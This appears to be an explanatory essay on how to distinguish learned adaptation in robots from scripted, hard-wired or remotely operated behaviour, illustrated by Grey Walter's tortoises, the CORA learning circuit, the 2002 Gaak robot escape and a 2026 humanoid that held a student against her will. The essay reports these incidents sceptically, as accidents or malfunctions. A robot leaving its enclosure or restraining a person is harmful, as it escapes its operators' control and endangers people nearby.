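# Telling learned adaptation from scripted or hard-wired behaviour in robots

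## What learning means in a robot, and what else can look like it

Some robots learn, meaning that their behaviour improves because of what has happened to them. Others repeat movements that an engineer fixed in advance, respond to a sensor through a circuit that never changes, or carry out the commands of a person off camera. These can look the same from outside, because an onlooker sees the movement and little of what produced it. Observers therefore sometimes call any of them learned, clever or deliberate. The study of animal behaviour has the same problem, and psychologists were already disputing in the nineteenth century how much one clever act can prove.

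In an invented example, a bystander films a wheeled robot in a fenced pen as it rolls to the gate, pushes it open and leaves. At least nine competing explanations of how the robot came to do this fit the film.

### Nine ways out of the pen

A person with a radio link may have steered the robot. Engineers call control from a distance teleoperation, and it has a living counterpart in the sheepdog trials that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, in *The Animal Mind*, described. The dog obeys six or eight whistle signals, and the plan for getting the sheep into the fold is the shepherd's. (Morgan later allowed that the dog might have a plan too, subordinate to its master's.)

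If no operator was steering, the robot may have replayed a script, a sequence of movements fixed in advance, such as two metres forward, a left turn, then one metre forward. Or its behaviour may be hard-wired, meaning that the designer's circuit or program links a response to a sensor reading and experience does not change the link. A robot built to drive towards bright light will leave the pen if the gap beside the gate is the brightest thing in view. Feedback control is similar. The robot keeps measuring its distance and angle to the gate and correcting its course, using a rule that stays the same. If somebody kicks the robot sideways, it will swing back on course, which looks attentive but requires no learning.

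A robot's behaviour may come mostly from its body and surroundings. In *worms as particle sweepers* (2026), University of Amsterdam physicists describe simple, brainless robots, joined by flexible rubber links, that sweep scattered particles into clusters much as living aquatic worms do. Motion and flexibility were enough to reproduce the effect. Likewise, a robot that drives blindly and rubs along a fence will end up outside, since the gate is the only place where the fence gives way. A robot that got out may also have hit the gate once by accident.

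The remaining explanations involve training. A policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions, and today it is often a neural network. The network's weights are stored numbers that normally change during training and stay fixed in use. Many networks also have internal state, which is temporary activity that carries information from one moment to the next without changing the weights. A policy trained last month on other gates may have produced the right push at the first attempt. Alternatively, the robot may have tried several stretches of fence that afternoon, and traces of those attempts in its internal state may have altered the later ones, which is called in-context adaptation. Or a training procedure may have been running on the robot itself, changing its weights between attempts.

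Real machines can also arrive at the same behaviour in very different ways, and a short clip may not show which of them learned it. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) discusses two-legged machines without motors or controllers that walk down a gentle slope with a strikingly human gait. Gravity and the shape of their legs are enough to keep them walking. The team's Cornell robot walks on level ground with sensors that detect only contact with the floor. When one foot lands, the opposite ankle pushes off. The team's MIT robot learned to walk by making small random changes at every step to the 35 adjustable numbers in its controller, measuring the effect on its walking and shifting the numbers in the direction that helped. Before learning, it lost energy with each step on a level floor and came to rest. After about ten minutes, or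 600 steps, it held a steady rhythm.

### The parts of learned adaptation

Learned adaptation is a lasting change in a robot's behaviour that is caused by the robot's own experience and improves its performance. Each part of this definition rules out some of the other things that can look like learning.

If a robot's behaviour does not change, there is nothing for experience to explain. A script, a hard-wired response, a feedback controller and a fixed policy can all open a gate on the hundredth day just as they did on the first. Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* describes two dogs that could open a latch, only one of which improved with practice. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, used to let himself out by lifting the latch of the garden gate with his head, and Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony put his head between the railings here and there for three or four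 minutes and lifted the latch by chance. Over about a dozen outings in nearly three weeks, he poked in fewer wrong places, until he went straight to the right one. One of Morgan's students observed a staghound that opened a latched door by scratching all over it until a paw struck the handle. A passer-by would have thought the staghound knew how to open a door, but it did this for about three years and got no better.

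It is harder to establish why behaviour changed than that it changed. If the robot leaves the pen faster each day, a remote operator may be improving with practice, in which case the relevant experience is the operator's. The hinge may also be working loose, or the motors may run more freely once warm. In *What is learning?*, De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors define learning as changes in behaviour that result from regularities in the environment, and they treat every claim of learning as a hypothesis about a cause. Testing that hypothesis means varying the suspected regularity while holding everything else constant. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and the reflex later disappears. The disappearance is learning if repeated touching causes it, but not if the brain simply matures, and only a difference in the amount of touching could show which is true. For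 a dog that salivates at a light that always precedes food, the control is a dog that gets as many lights and as much food, but unpaired. For the robot, the control is a second robot that spends equal time in the pen while the gate opens at random moments unrelated to its pushing. If the second robot improves as much as the first, the link between pushing and getting out had little to do with the improvement.

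De Houwer and colleagues count even a change for the worse as learning if a regularity caused it, and *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* extends this functional kind of definition to machines. Learned adaptation is narrower. It requires improvement, because public claims about robots are nearly always that they got better at something. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports on simulated robots that built up a memory of their experience over 100 trials. On one block-sorting task, all three methods compared declined late in the run. The version with a frozen policy and a changing memory succeeded in 61% of trials during the run, but in only 6% afterwards, when it used its accumulated memory from new starting positions. If the stored experience caused that drop, the change would count as learning under De Houwer and colleagues'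 definition, but not as learned adaptation.

Requiring the effect to persist rules out the lucky bump, which has no lasting effect, and the course correction, which ends when the disturbance ends. It also rules out something like a startle, the brief reaction to a single loud bang, which De Houwer and colleagues exclude from their own definition. No fixed duration suits every case, but a reasonable minimum is that the effect carries over into a new attempt, after somebody has put the robot and the gate back where they started. An effect that appears only after a delay can still count as learning. Rats that explore a maze without food may show no benefit until food appears in it, and then find the food faster.

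### Trained earlier, or learning now

In public discussions of robots, people often confuse the question of whether training produced a behaviour with the question of whether the robot is learning now.

Much current robot training starts from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains the procedure with a robot that moves a book. An expert supplies recordings that pair what the robot observed with what it did, and from these a policy learns to produce actions from camera images. In use, the policy keeps receiving new observations. Diffusion Policy, a well-known design, generates a short stretch of movement, executes part of it, then observes again and generates the next stretch. A robot with such a policy can follow a gate that somebody drags along the fence, using a skill it learned earlier, while its weights stay the same.

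This arrangement is usual for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a score for success or failure drives the changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call it "train-then-fix" in *Position*, a paper arguing that deployed systems should keep learning. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the controllers that have steered stratospheric balloons. Engineers trained these extensively beforehand and held them fixed during use.

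The two questions therefore have four combinations of answers. AlphaGo had already learned before its match and was no longer learning. The MIT walking robot started with no knowledge of control and learned on the laboratory floor. A scripted robot has not learned and is not learning. The fourth combination, a robot that was trained beforehand and also adapts in use, causes most of the confusion, because people take "the weights were fixed" to mean either that the robot cannot be adapting or that it needed no training. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that a system whose weights are fixed in use may still have needed training or experience on robots.

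The first mistake has a longer history and comes partly from terminology. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, reserve "learning" for weight changes during an individual's lifetime that make it better adapted. They distinguish this from artificial evolution, in which a program selects and mutates controllers over many generations, so that a population may improve while no single robot does. They also note that neural network researchers usually call lasting weight changes "learning" and the activity of neurons in loops "memory". Yet they point out that the two can produce similar behaviour, and that evolved networks with fixed weights can show every outward sign of learning.

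### Where the change is stored

A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, offers a cleaner way to sort these cases, by the place where new information ends up. In simplified notation, a policy computes

action = *π*(*h*, *C*; *θ*)

where *h* is the history of the current attempt, *C* is any further context, such as an instruction, a demonstration or a record of earlier attempts, and *θ* stands for the weights. Adaptation through context leaves *θ* as it was and changes *h* or *C*. Adaptation through parameters changes *θ*. There is also a third possibility, in which the robot's software saves a revised program or a set of notes outside the network and uses it next time.

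The sorting matters because each storage place has its own reset. To test whether a supplied demonstration is responsible for an improvement, an experimenter takes it away. For internal state, the experimenter clears it; for stored episodes, blocks their retrieval; for changed weights, restores the old ones. Huang and colleagues also insist on separating a physical reset from a memory reset. Putting the robot back in the middle of the pen removes its progress and leaves its memory alone. Clearing the memory does the opposite. The benefit of experience at attempt *n* is then a subtraction:

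reuse gain = success rate with memory kept − success rate with memory cleared

with the task, the starting position, the number of earlier attempts and everything else the same. The success rate has to be the rate at that attempt. Counting whether the robot has succeeded at least once so far would credit it with learning for merely having had more tries.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a clean example in *RopeFormer*, where robots swing, twirl and whip ropes of unknown weight and stiffness. Each trial is one attempt, from the starting position to the end or the time limit. Between trials, the rope and robot returned to the start, but the policy kept its internal state, and its weights never changed. In simulation, the researchers ran the same policy on 384 ropes for five trials each, once with its memory kept across trials and once with it cleared before each new trial. In the one-armed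 swinging task, the rope reached the commanded motion sooner and more often when the memory was kept. On a real humanoid with ropes new to the policy, the time needed fell by 30.9% between the first and third trials for swinging and by 33.9% for twirling, and whip hits rose from an average of 0.2 to 2.3 out of three. The hardware figures show improvement with practice, but only the simulation comparison ties improvement to memory, and it rests on one training run for each version of the policy. The example has all four parts of learned adaptation, though the last is limited because the effect lasts through a physical reset but ends when the memory is cleared.

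Some designs are borderline cases. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) built a policy containing small networks whose "fast weights" change at every time step while the robot works. The remaining "slow" weights stay frozen, and each new run begins from the same initial fast weights. After being given a single video of a person assembling a circuit in a new arrangement, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the comparison policies failed every time. Jiang and colleagues describe this as in-context adaptation, with the fast weights serving as the network's running state. Huang and colleagues would classify it as parameter adaptation, because they apply that term to any change to a neural component during use. The label matters little as long as the experimenter knows to reset the fast weights to their starting values.

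### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about a robot's behaviour comes from reading records of how people built and ran it, observing how it responds to controlled changes, and measuring or altering its internals.

Records include the program, the training data, the operator's logs and the number of attempts made to get a film. They can settle a dispute at once. A log of joystick commands, for example, would show that a person was controlling the robot. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* recommends that developers report how they trained a policy to use context, how much context it receives and when its memory resets. But outsiders seldom have these records and must often take the maker's word.

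Controlled changes can test a robot without access to its internal workings. A nuisance change, such as repainting the gate, does not alter the correct action, so a competent robot should carry on. A counterfactual change, such as moving the gate, makes a different action correct, and a robot that still drives to the old spot is not responding to the gate's current position. Morgan made a counterfactual change when he threw a rubber ball for the dog Tony, who had learned to cut off its rebound from one side of a corner. When Morgan threw it against the other side, Tony ran the old course and failed to find the ball for eleven minutes. He had learned a short cut but evidently nothing general about rebounds. For a robot that adapts from demonstrations or stored experience, the corresponding test is to run the same policy with the right context, the wrong context and no context.

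Tests of a robot's internal workings include the resets already described and some finer tools. An ablation removes or disables one component or input to show what behaviour depends on it. A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact, such as the position of the gate, from a network's internal state. State replacement swaps in part of the internal state from another situation to test whether the behaviour changes to match. These tests come closest to identifying the cause of behaviour, but they can miss an effect of experience or wrongly suggest one. Huang and colleagues point out that the same information may survive in a second store after an experimenter clears the first, so an unchanged result does not prove that experience was irrelevant. They also require that the policy still receive input in a valid form, because a robot that fails after its memory is carelessly cleared may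 simply be broken.

The table applies three tests to the pen. The first is to move the gate to another side of the fence. The second is to clear the robot's internal state but leave its weights alone. The third uses a twin that has the same hardware, program and original weights but has never been in the pen.

| Explanation | Gate moved | Internal state cleared | Twin with no time in the pen |
|---|---|---|---|
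| Teleoperation | Leaves by the new gate, if the operator can see it | No effect | Leaves equally well with the same operator |
| Script | Drives to the old place | No effect once the script restarts | Leaves equally well |
| Hard-wired response | Leaves if the triggering cue moved with the gate | No effect | Leaves equally well |
| Feedback control | Leaves if the sensors track the gate; fails if the target is a stored position | At most a brief disturbance | Leaves equally well |
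| Body and surroundings | Leaves wherever the fence gives way, perhaps after a longer time | No effect | Leaves equally well |
| Accident | Leaves only by another accident | No effect | Leaves about as rarely |
| Policy trained earlier, now fixed | Leaves if training covered such changes; no gain with repetition | At most a brief loss of place in the task | Leaves equally well; fails if the earlier training is missing too |
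| In-context adaptation | Slow at first, then faster over repeated trials | Falls back to the level of a first trial | Starts at the level of a first trial, then improves |
| Change of weights on the spot | Slow at first, then faster over repeated trials | Keeps most of the gain; loses it when the old weights return | Starts at the level of a first trial, then improves |

Several rows agree in two or all three columns. A skilled operator and a well-trained fixed policy are nearly impossible to tell apart by these tests, and the quickest way to distinguish them is to cut the radio link. A hard-wired response and a fixed policy can also match in every column, in which case an observer has to find out whether there was any training or run the network with its training removed. The two kinds of on-the-spot adaptation differ only when the memory is cleared. Every prediction concerns a rate over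 repeated trials, and an observer can infer almost nothing about a rate from a film of one exit.

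## Grey Walter's tortoises: two-valve circuits that seemed self-aware

In December 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press Elmer and Elsie, two small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. He had built them at home in Bristol with help from his wife and colleague Vivian. One newspaper reported that they could climb stairs, dance a jig and recharge themselves from the light in a room. Their behaviour was hard-wired, produced by a circuit with two amplifying valves that experience did not alter. In notes from about 1960, Walter wrote that a tortoise could not learn from experience, "though another similar model can".

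Walter's published articles described the robots vividly but explained so little of the circuit that readers could not work out how each act arose. Owen Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, pieced the mechanism together from Walter's unpublished notes, a circuit diagram and a set of photographs in the archive of the Burden Neurological Institute, where Walter worked. (The diagram belongs to six tortoises from 1951, which differed from the first two only in detail.)

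### From circuit to behaviour

A tortoise ran on three wheels, and the front wheel both drove and steered. A photocell sat above that wheel on the same upright column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pushing. One motor drove the wheel forward, and another turned the column in full circles in one direction. The shell hung from a rubber mount and closed a switch when it touched something or tipped on a slope. A small headlamp shone through a hole in the front.

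Two valves (vacuum tubes) and two relays (electrically operated switches) connected the sensors to the motors. The valves amplified the photocell's signal in two stages. A bright light changed the signal enough to operate relay 1 after the first stage, while a moderate light could operate only relay 2, after both stages. Each relay sent current to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 2 delivered full power, while relay 1 delivered about half because its current passed through the headlamp and a resistor. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) gives the small set of resulting states.

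| Light on the photocell | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Lit |
| Moderate | On | On | Full speed | Stopped | Dark |
| Bright | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Lit |

The headlamp therefore glowed only while the steering motor was running. Walter had put it there to show onlookers what the steering was doing.

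In the dark, the robot moved slowly forward while its steering turned constantly, so it traced a looping path like that of a point on a rolling wheel. Walter called this exploration. When the photocell swept across a lamp, the steering stopped and the robot set off at full speed. The wheel stayed pointed at the lamp, but unless it was also in line with the body, the robot followed a curve and the lamp left the photocell's view. The steering then restarted and the column swung round, often by nearly a full turn, until the photocell picked up the lamp again, closer to straight ahead. Each repetition reduced the error, so this was a clumsy form of feedback control. Walter pointed out that two photocells would have kept the robot closer to its beam, though it would then have needed aiming and would have stopped searching the room.

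As the robot approached the lamp, the light reaching it strengthened quickly, because halving the distance makes the light four times as bright. Once the light was strong enough to switch relay 1 off, the steering motor started at half speed and the robot veered away.

The touch switch fed the output of the second valve back into the first, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. About once a second the circuit flipped between the top and bottom rows of the table, so the robot pushed, turned and pushed again until the shell swung free. An oscillating circuit cannot amplify the photocell's signal, so lamps had no effect on the robot until about a second after it got clear. Walter described this as discernment, as if the tortoise had put a tempting goal aside to deal with a practical problem. A tortoise that wandered among lightweight objects would also butt them out of its way until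 they sometimes seemed to stand neatly along the wall. In his notes, Walter explained this apparent tidiness more soberly, as a by-product of simple reflexes.

The tortoise returned to its hutch to recharge because of a quirk of the circuit. The hutch contained a 20-watt lamp and a charger. When the battery was fresh, the lamp was bright enough to repel the robot. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the lamp no longer made the robot veer away and the robot drove right up to it. The charger then held the robot still until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled it again. The circuit did not measure the battery's charge or store a route to the hutch.

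The design should work in theory, but Holland found no record that a tortoise ever completed the whole cycle. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement never had a charger. The photographs do show that Elsie could follow the light into the hutch.

A BBC newsreel gave viewers a much better impression of the tortoises. *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* (Rettschlag, 2025) dates it to 17 February 1950. The commentary said that when Elsie's batteries began to fail, "she automatically runs home to her kennel for charging up". Holland analysed the film, the only known footage of the first two tortoises in action, and found that one tortoise's obstacle response did not work. Part of the film runs at double speed, and somebody had almost certainly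 disabled the steering for the last scene, in which Elsie heads straight for the hutch.

That straight line is suspicious because a working tortoise's circuit normally makes it approach a lamp in curves, with pauses to scan. In two of the archive's photographs, Elsie's route into the hutch from the left differs from the one from the right, because the photocell turned in only one direction. The change of film speed also matters, since a tortoise's speed is one of the few outward signs of its circuit's state.

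Rettschlag also notices that in this newsreel and a short film from 1951, a tortoise occasionally stalls until a human hand puts it right. This fits *The Grey Walter Online Archive* of the University of the West of England, which describes Elmer and Elsie as unreliable machines that needed frequent attention. The tortoises did seek light, as the photographs confirm. But the film is poor evidence that a robot with a failing battery would take itself home, although its last scene seemed to prove this.

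### The dance in front of the mirror

Walter's most famous claim concerns how the tortoises behaved in front of a mirror. Rettschlag quotes his account of first seeing this. One evening a tortoise wandered into the hall of his house, where a mirror happened to be leaning against the wall. Walter and his companions heard a strange squealing, hurried out in case something had gone badly wrong, and found the robot moving unsteadily in front of the glass.

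The web history *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reprints Walter's fullest description of a tortoise at a mirror, from his 1953 book *The Living Brain*. The tortoise lingers, "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". Walter wrote that, on purely empirical grounds, the same behaviour in an animal might count as "evidence of some degree of self-awareness". He added that many quite advanced animals do worse, since they treat their reflection as another animal.

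The table of relay states is enough to explain the dance. While the tortoise scans in the dark, the steering motor runs and the headlamp glows. When the photocell turns to face the mirror, it detects the headlamp's reflection and relay 2 switches on. This stops the steering, speeds up the drive and turns off the lamp. With the reflection gone, relay 2 switches off, the steering restarts and the lamp comes back on. The cycle repeats for as long as the photocell faces the mirror. The lamp flickers because the robot keeps switching off the light that attracts it, and the robot jigs because the same relay also switches the motors.

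Walter gave this explanation himself. In a 1954 talk he said that the effect had surprised him, though he should have been able to predict it. He still thought the word "self-recognition" could be defended because, by his account, the dance appeared always and only when a tortoise was responding to its own reflection. A typescript from the institute, probably by Walter, goes further, suggesting that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the surroundings.

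The dance is less specific to mirrors than it sounds. Walter's 1950 article mentions that light reflected from a white surface has the same effect, so a pale wall would work as well as a mirror. The circuit should also flicker in the same way, without any reflection, if an experimenter set up a separate lamp to go out whenever the photocell detected it. Unscrewing the tortoise's headlamp should end the dance in front of any mirror. The dance is therefore a sign that a light goes out when the photocell detects it, which requires much less than self-awareness.

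Walter's remark can be read more as a challenge to the test than as praise of the tortoise. When critics objected that the mirror behaviour was only a trick, he replied that biologists would accept the same behaviour from a real animal as proof of recognition. In 1963 he argued that anyone who thinks self-identification is more than a reflex running through the environment should define it more strictly. This is a fair objection to judging animals by one striking reaction to a mirror, but it gives no reason to credit the tortoise with self-recognition, because the lamp and relays already explain all of its flickering.

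The photograph Walter used to illustrate the dance raises a further difficulty. It is a long exposure of Elsie in front of a mirror, with a lit candle on the robot's back to record its path in a dark room. Holland points out that the candle and its reflection were by far the brightest lights the camera recorded, and presumably the brightest that reached the photocell. A candle burns steadily whatever the relays do, so it cannot take part in the on-and-off loop. The trace doesn't match the dance either, because it is a regular zigzag, whereas the drawing published in 1950 shows an irregular tangle. Holland thinks the robot was probably approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the mirror, backing off through its obstacle response and approaching again.

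Another photograph supports this reading. According to the typescript that describes it, Elsie caught sight of its own candle in a polished fire-screen and spent some time "chasing its tail", so a reflected candle could attract the robot. Yet in the 1954 talk Walter presented the zigzag beside the mirror as the pattern that appears only when a tortoise reacts to itself. The mirror photograph therefore has at least three rival explanations: self-recognition, the headlamp loop and the candle. The candle fits best, but an onlooker would be least likely to think of it because it was there only for the camera.

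The headlamp dance may still have happened, since the circuit should produce it and there is no candle in the story of the hall. Later attempts to see it have had mixed results. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* includes a visitor's report from Bristol in 2009 that the builders of two replica tortoises could not reproduce the behaviour satisfactorily. UWE is confident that the replicas, which date from 1995, behave like the originals, but they copy the 1951 design and have modern motors, so their failure is only modest evidence about Elmer and Elsie. In February 2026 the magazine *Nautilus* still repeated the remark about self-awareness without mentioning the headlamp loop or the candle.

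### Two cells and seven arrangements

Walter's argument about what an observer can find out is better than the one from the mirror. He built the tortoises to test the idea that a brain's powers depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they are connected. To see how connections might matter, he imagined a creature with only two nerve cells, A and B. Activity in A produces behaviour *a*, and activity in B produces behaviour *b*. Holland quotes the seven cases that Walter distinguished.

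| State of the two cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither active | None |
| A active | *a* |
| B active | *b* |
| Both active, independently | *a* and *b* mixed together |
| A drives B | *b*, subordinate to A |
| B drives A | *a*, subordinate to B |
| Each drives the other | *a* and *b* in alternation |

Walter wrote that someone could identify the first four cases by simple observation. For the other three, they would have to operate on the system and, in his phrase, dissect out the arrows.

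In the first four rows the cells are unconnected, and the rows differ only in which cells are active. Each of the last three rows has a different connection. An observer can tell from behaviour which cells are active, but has to guess how they are connected. If a creature does only *b*, cell B may be working alone or A may be driving it. Cutting any link from A to B would show which, because *b* would stop only if it depended on A. Alternation is more conspicuous but also ambiguous, since an outside rhythm could be switching two unconnected cells on in turn.

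A single added connection changes the tortoise's behaviour when it touches something. Closing the touch switch connects the second valve back to the first, and a machine that was approaching lamps starts to push and turn about once a second. Someone who saw only this behaviour might well look for a separate avoidance mechanism inside, although the tortoise doesn't have one.

Walter calculated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10<sup>300,000</sup> ways. A simple count gives a figure of that size. Each element can link to any of the other 999, which makes 999,000 possible links, and since each link is either present or absent, there are 2<sup>999,000</sup> arrangements, or roughly 10<sup>300,700</sup>. The size of the number encouraged Walter, because it meant that a modest number of parts could produce an enormous range of behaviour, even if many of the arrangements were useless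 or lethal. It also makes it hard to work backwards from behaviour to mechanism, because a great many arrangements can remain possible even after the observed behaviour has ruled out many others.

One of Walter's own photographs traces Elsie approaching a bright lamp and then circling it at a distance. The institute's typescript presents this as a search for the best level of light, in the spirit of the classical philosophers' ideal of moderation. On that account, the robot turned away because the light became strong enough to trigger its veering response. Holland replies that a more mundane explanation fits the trace equally well. The lamp may have kept slipping out of the photocell's view, as it did on every approach, so that the robot resumed scanning and failed to get any nearer. The photograph can't settle the question, because both mechanisms leave the same kind of path. An experimenter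 with access to the circuit could hold relay 1 on, which disables the veering response, and run Elsie again. If the robot still circled at a distance, the veering response was not responsible.

If two mechanisms respond the same way to every change in surroundings that an observer has tried, the observer must either try a new change or open the machine to tell them apart.

### CORA, the circuit that could learn

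The "similar model" that could learn from experience used a device called CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. Walter had studied conditioning with visiting students of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist whose dogs salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. He wanted a circuit that would do something comparable.

Margaret Boden explains in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that CORA received two signals in quick succession, and at first only the later one produced a response. After enough pairings, the earlier signal produced the response alone. An ordinary tortoise doesn't respond to a whistle. If Walter repeatedly blew one just before a flash of light, a tortoise with CORA would begin to approach at the whistle. If the whistle repeatedly came just before contact with an obstacle, it would begin to move away. The circuit stored the association between the two signals, but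 the association faded, and the response to the whistle disappeared unless the pairing was occasionally repeated.

Rettschlag quotes Walter's account of a trial in which a moving model had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. Walter blew a police whistle and kicked the robot about a dozen times. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the robot avoided the place as though the stool were still there. Elmer and Elsie would have avoided the stool on contact but, once it was gone, would have driven straight through the empty space, no matter how often they had been kicked.

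This behaviour has most of the features of learned adaptation, but dodging at a whistle is an improvement only while whistles still precede obstacles. Showing that the pairing caused the change would also require an unpaired control. Less inference is needed with CORA, because Walter knew he had built in a circuit whose state changed when signals coincided.

Walter described his next experiment in psychological terms, as he had the robot's behaviour at the mirror. He tried to teach the robot that one note of a whistle meant an obstacle and another meant food. When both notes sounded, it went off into the dark and stayed there for minutes without responding, in what he called a sulk. He compared this to a neurosis and joked about cures. The "shock" treatment was to switch the circuits off and start afresh, which would now be called a memory reset. The "surgery" was to remove the learning circuit,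 which would now be called an ablation.

It is uncertain whether any tortoise ever carried CORA. Boden writes that it worked only as a static box on the workbench and that Walter never built it into a mobile tortoise, although he seems to have intended to. She also writes that he connected it to the circuitry of a moving one, presumably to demonstrate learning in action. The surviving device, which the engineer Bunny Warren built around 1953, measures 330 by 230 by 310 millimetres according to the Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, 'CORA', England, 1950-1953*. That is far too big to fit inside a tortoise, whose wheelbase Walter gave as about 150 millimetres.

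An earlier and smaller version may have existed. Walter's talks describe a moving model "equipped with" a learning device, and a newspaper report from a conference in Paris in January 1951 describes Cora as a red-and-black, tortoise-like machine that came to a whistle after the sound had been paired with a torch beam 20 times. If Boden is right, these accounts conflate a mobile robot with a box on a bench. The association would have been just as real, but the robot's memory would have been in the box rather than on board.

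## An escape in 2002 and a hug in 2026: explaining an act nobody tested

In June 2002 a robot called Gaak got out of a pen at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, and reached the car park. In April 2026 a humanoid robot at a university in Xi'an, China, turned aside from its dance routine and put its arms around a student. Holland could check Walter's stories about his tortoises against a surviving circuit diagram, but the public evidence for these two events is limited to press reports and a video of the second. Nobody in those reports tried to make either robot repeat what it did.

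### Gaak's fifteen minutes

Gaak was part of a public experiment in which robot predators hunted robot prey for energy. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, published shortly before the show opened on 27 March 2002, describes the rules. Prey recharged their solar panels under bright lights, and predators drained the batteries of the prey they caught. Settings called "genes" determined where, when and how fast each robot moved in response to its sensors. Every so often the organisers would take the two robots with the most energy, copy half the genes of each into another robot, and replace the weakest robot with it. They planned to continue for two years.

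*Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) gives the fullest early account of the escape. On 19 June Gaak was out of the arena, in a small makeshift paddock. (It was there for minor repairs, according to a report from the newspaper The Age, reproduced in the blog post *Robot on the run*.) Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield University professor who led the project, turned away and came back 15 minutes later to find the paddock empty. A visitor arriving by car nearly ran Gaak over at the main entrance to the car park.

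The observations cover only where Gaak started, where it ended up and roughly how long it had. The account of it forcing its way out, rolling down an access slope and going through the front door is a plausible reconstruction. Sharkey went further, saying that the robots had "all learnt a significant amount" since March and that Gaak's ability to navigate out of the building had surprised everyone. But navigating would mean using information about where it was and where it was going, and a robot can end up outside a building without doing that.

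Later versions added to the journey. Boing Boing's *Evolutionary software-driven robot escapes from custody and goes dingo* has Gaak crossing a pasture. In the University of Oxford's *Escape of the Gaak*, a blog post about the ethics of war, the robot works its way along a barrier, finds a gap and crosses the car park to the M1 motorway. Finding a gap sounds more like the result of a search than breaking through a flimsy paddock does, but none of these accounts mentions anyone who saw how Gaak got out. The Oxford post still uses the story to illustrate how unpredictable learning machines are, which assumes that learning led to the escape.

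It isn't clear that Gaak itself had learned anything. Under the published rules, the genes changed when one robot replaced another, which Nolfi and Floreano would call evolution, not learning. The rules also rewarded energy, which predators drained from prey, so leaving for a car park with no prey would not have been rewarded. Selection might still have favoured habits that happen to help a robot get out, such as pushing hard at obstacles.

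The escape has several rival explanations. If the arena had produced useful habits, programs from June should get out of the paddock sooner and more often than programs from March. If Gaak wandered until a weak fence gave way and the slope carried it out, both sets of programs should do about equally well. The robots told friend from foe by infrared, and daylight contains a lot of it, so a bright doorway may have attracted a hunting robot. If so, it should head for whichever door is open and stop heading there when somebody covers it. A fault left over from the repair would affect only that machine until somebody fixed it. If a person let Gaak out, no robot should escape from a paddock under constant watch.

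A test could have separated most of these explanations. Sharkey's team would rebuild the paddock in the same place and give the robot 15 minutes per run with the front door open. They would load the June program and a March program into the same body in random order, so that worn motors or a bad repair affected both equally. Before each run, they would restore that run's program to its original state and clear any memory. The person who set the robot down and timed it would not know which program was running.

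If each program runs 40 times and about half the runs end in escape, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 22 percentage points only about one time in 20. So 30 escapes against 14 would be good evidence that the programs differ, while 22 against 18 would be very weak evidence. The team should also test programs from several robots, since Gaak's might be unusual.

Even a large gap would not show that success in the arena had caused it, because repeatedly mixing genes changes them whether or not the best hunters are the parents. The team would also need a third group of programs that had gone through as many replacements, but with parents chosen at random. If those escaped as often as the June programs, selection for hunting would not be the explanation. To test the claim about navigation, the team could close the front door, open another and level the slope. A robot that can find its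 way out should still escape, perhaps after a delay, but one that had been rolling downhill would not.

Nobody ran such a test. A dozen robots had been running for nearly three months, so even an unlikely accident had many chances to happen.

### The embrace in Xi'an

On 23 April 2026, the Xi'an robot was dancing with a student club at a sports meeting at Xi'an Eurasia University. *機器人表演突熊抱學生妹Coser不放 工作人員急上前拉開* (魏有德, 2026) describes the video. Soon after the dance began, the robot turned towards a student in costume, moved closer, put both arms around her and held on. She pushed but could not get free. Staff pulled the robot away and put it back in its place, where it carried on dancing to the music. The student was unhurt. These are observations, but the article's remark that the robot seemed attracted to the student is an interpretation.

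Other explanations soon followed. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robot creates flutter hugging student at a dance event in China* reports that some viewers wondered about "independent awareness", while others suspected an operator or a prearranged stunt. A university employee denied that anyone had programmed the move and said the robot had "made a mistake", calling it an AI program malfunction. The supplier, a company founded by alumni, blamed radio interference from drones. 聯合新聞網's *有自我意識？陸校園機器人表演「突轉身抱女學生」引騷動* reports that the company described severe interference in the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands and called the hug an "unexpected cute moment".

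Gao Huan, who works on intelligence and cognition at Chongqing Normal University, thought a fault in motion control or execution was a more likely explanation than awareness. Gao said that stage robots usually follow scripts, and that they can make unplanned contact if they misjudge their position or a human performer stands in the wrong place.

The return to dancing may be a clue, because a script that had never stopped running would look exactly the same from the audience. The hug could even have been an ordinary arm movement from the routine, performed while the robot was facing the wrong way and standing too close. This is also a guess, but someone with the robot's records could check it by comparing its arm angles during the hug with those at the same point in a rehearsal.

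The table sets out what each explanation predicts if the company repeats the routine with a padded dummy in the student's place.

| Explanation | Repeat with a dummy | What the records should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picked out the student | It approaches the same costume wherever the dummy stands | Camera data that selected a target |
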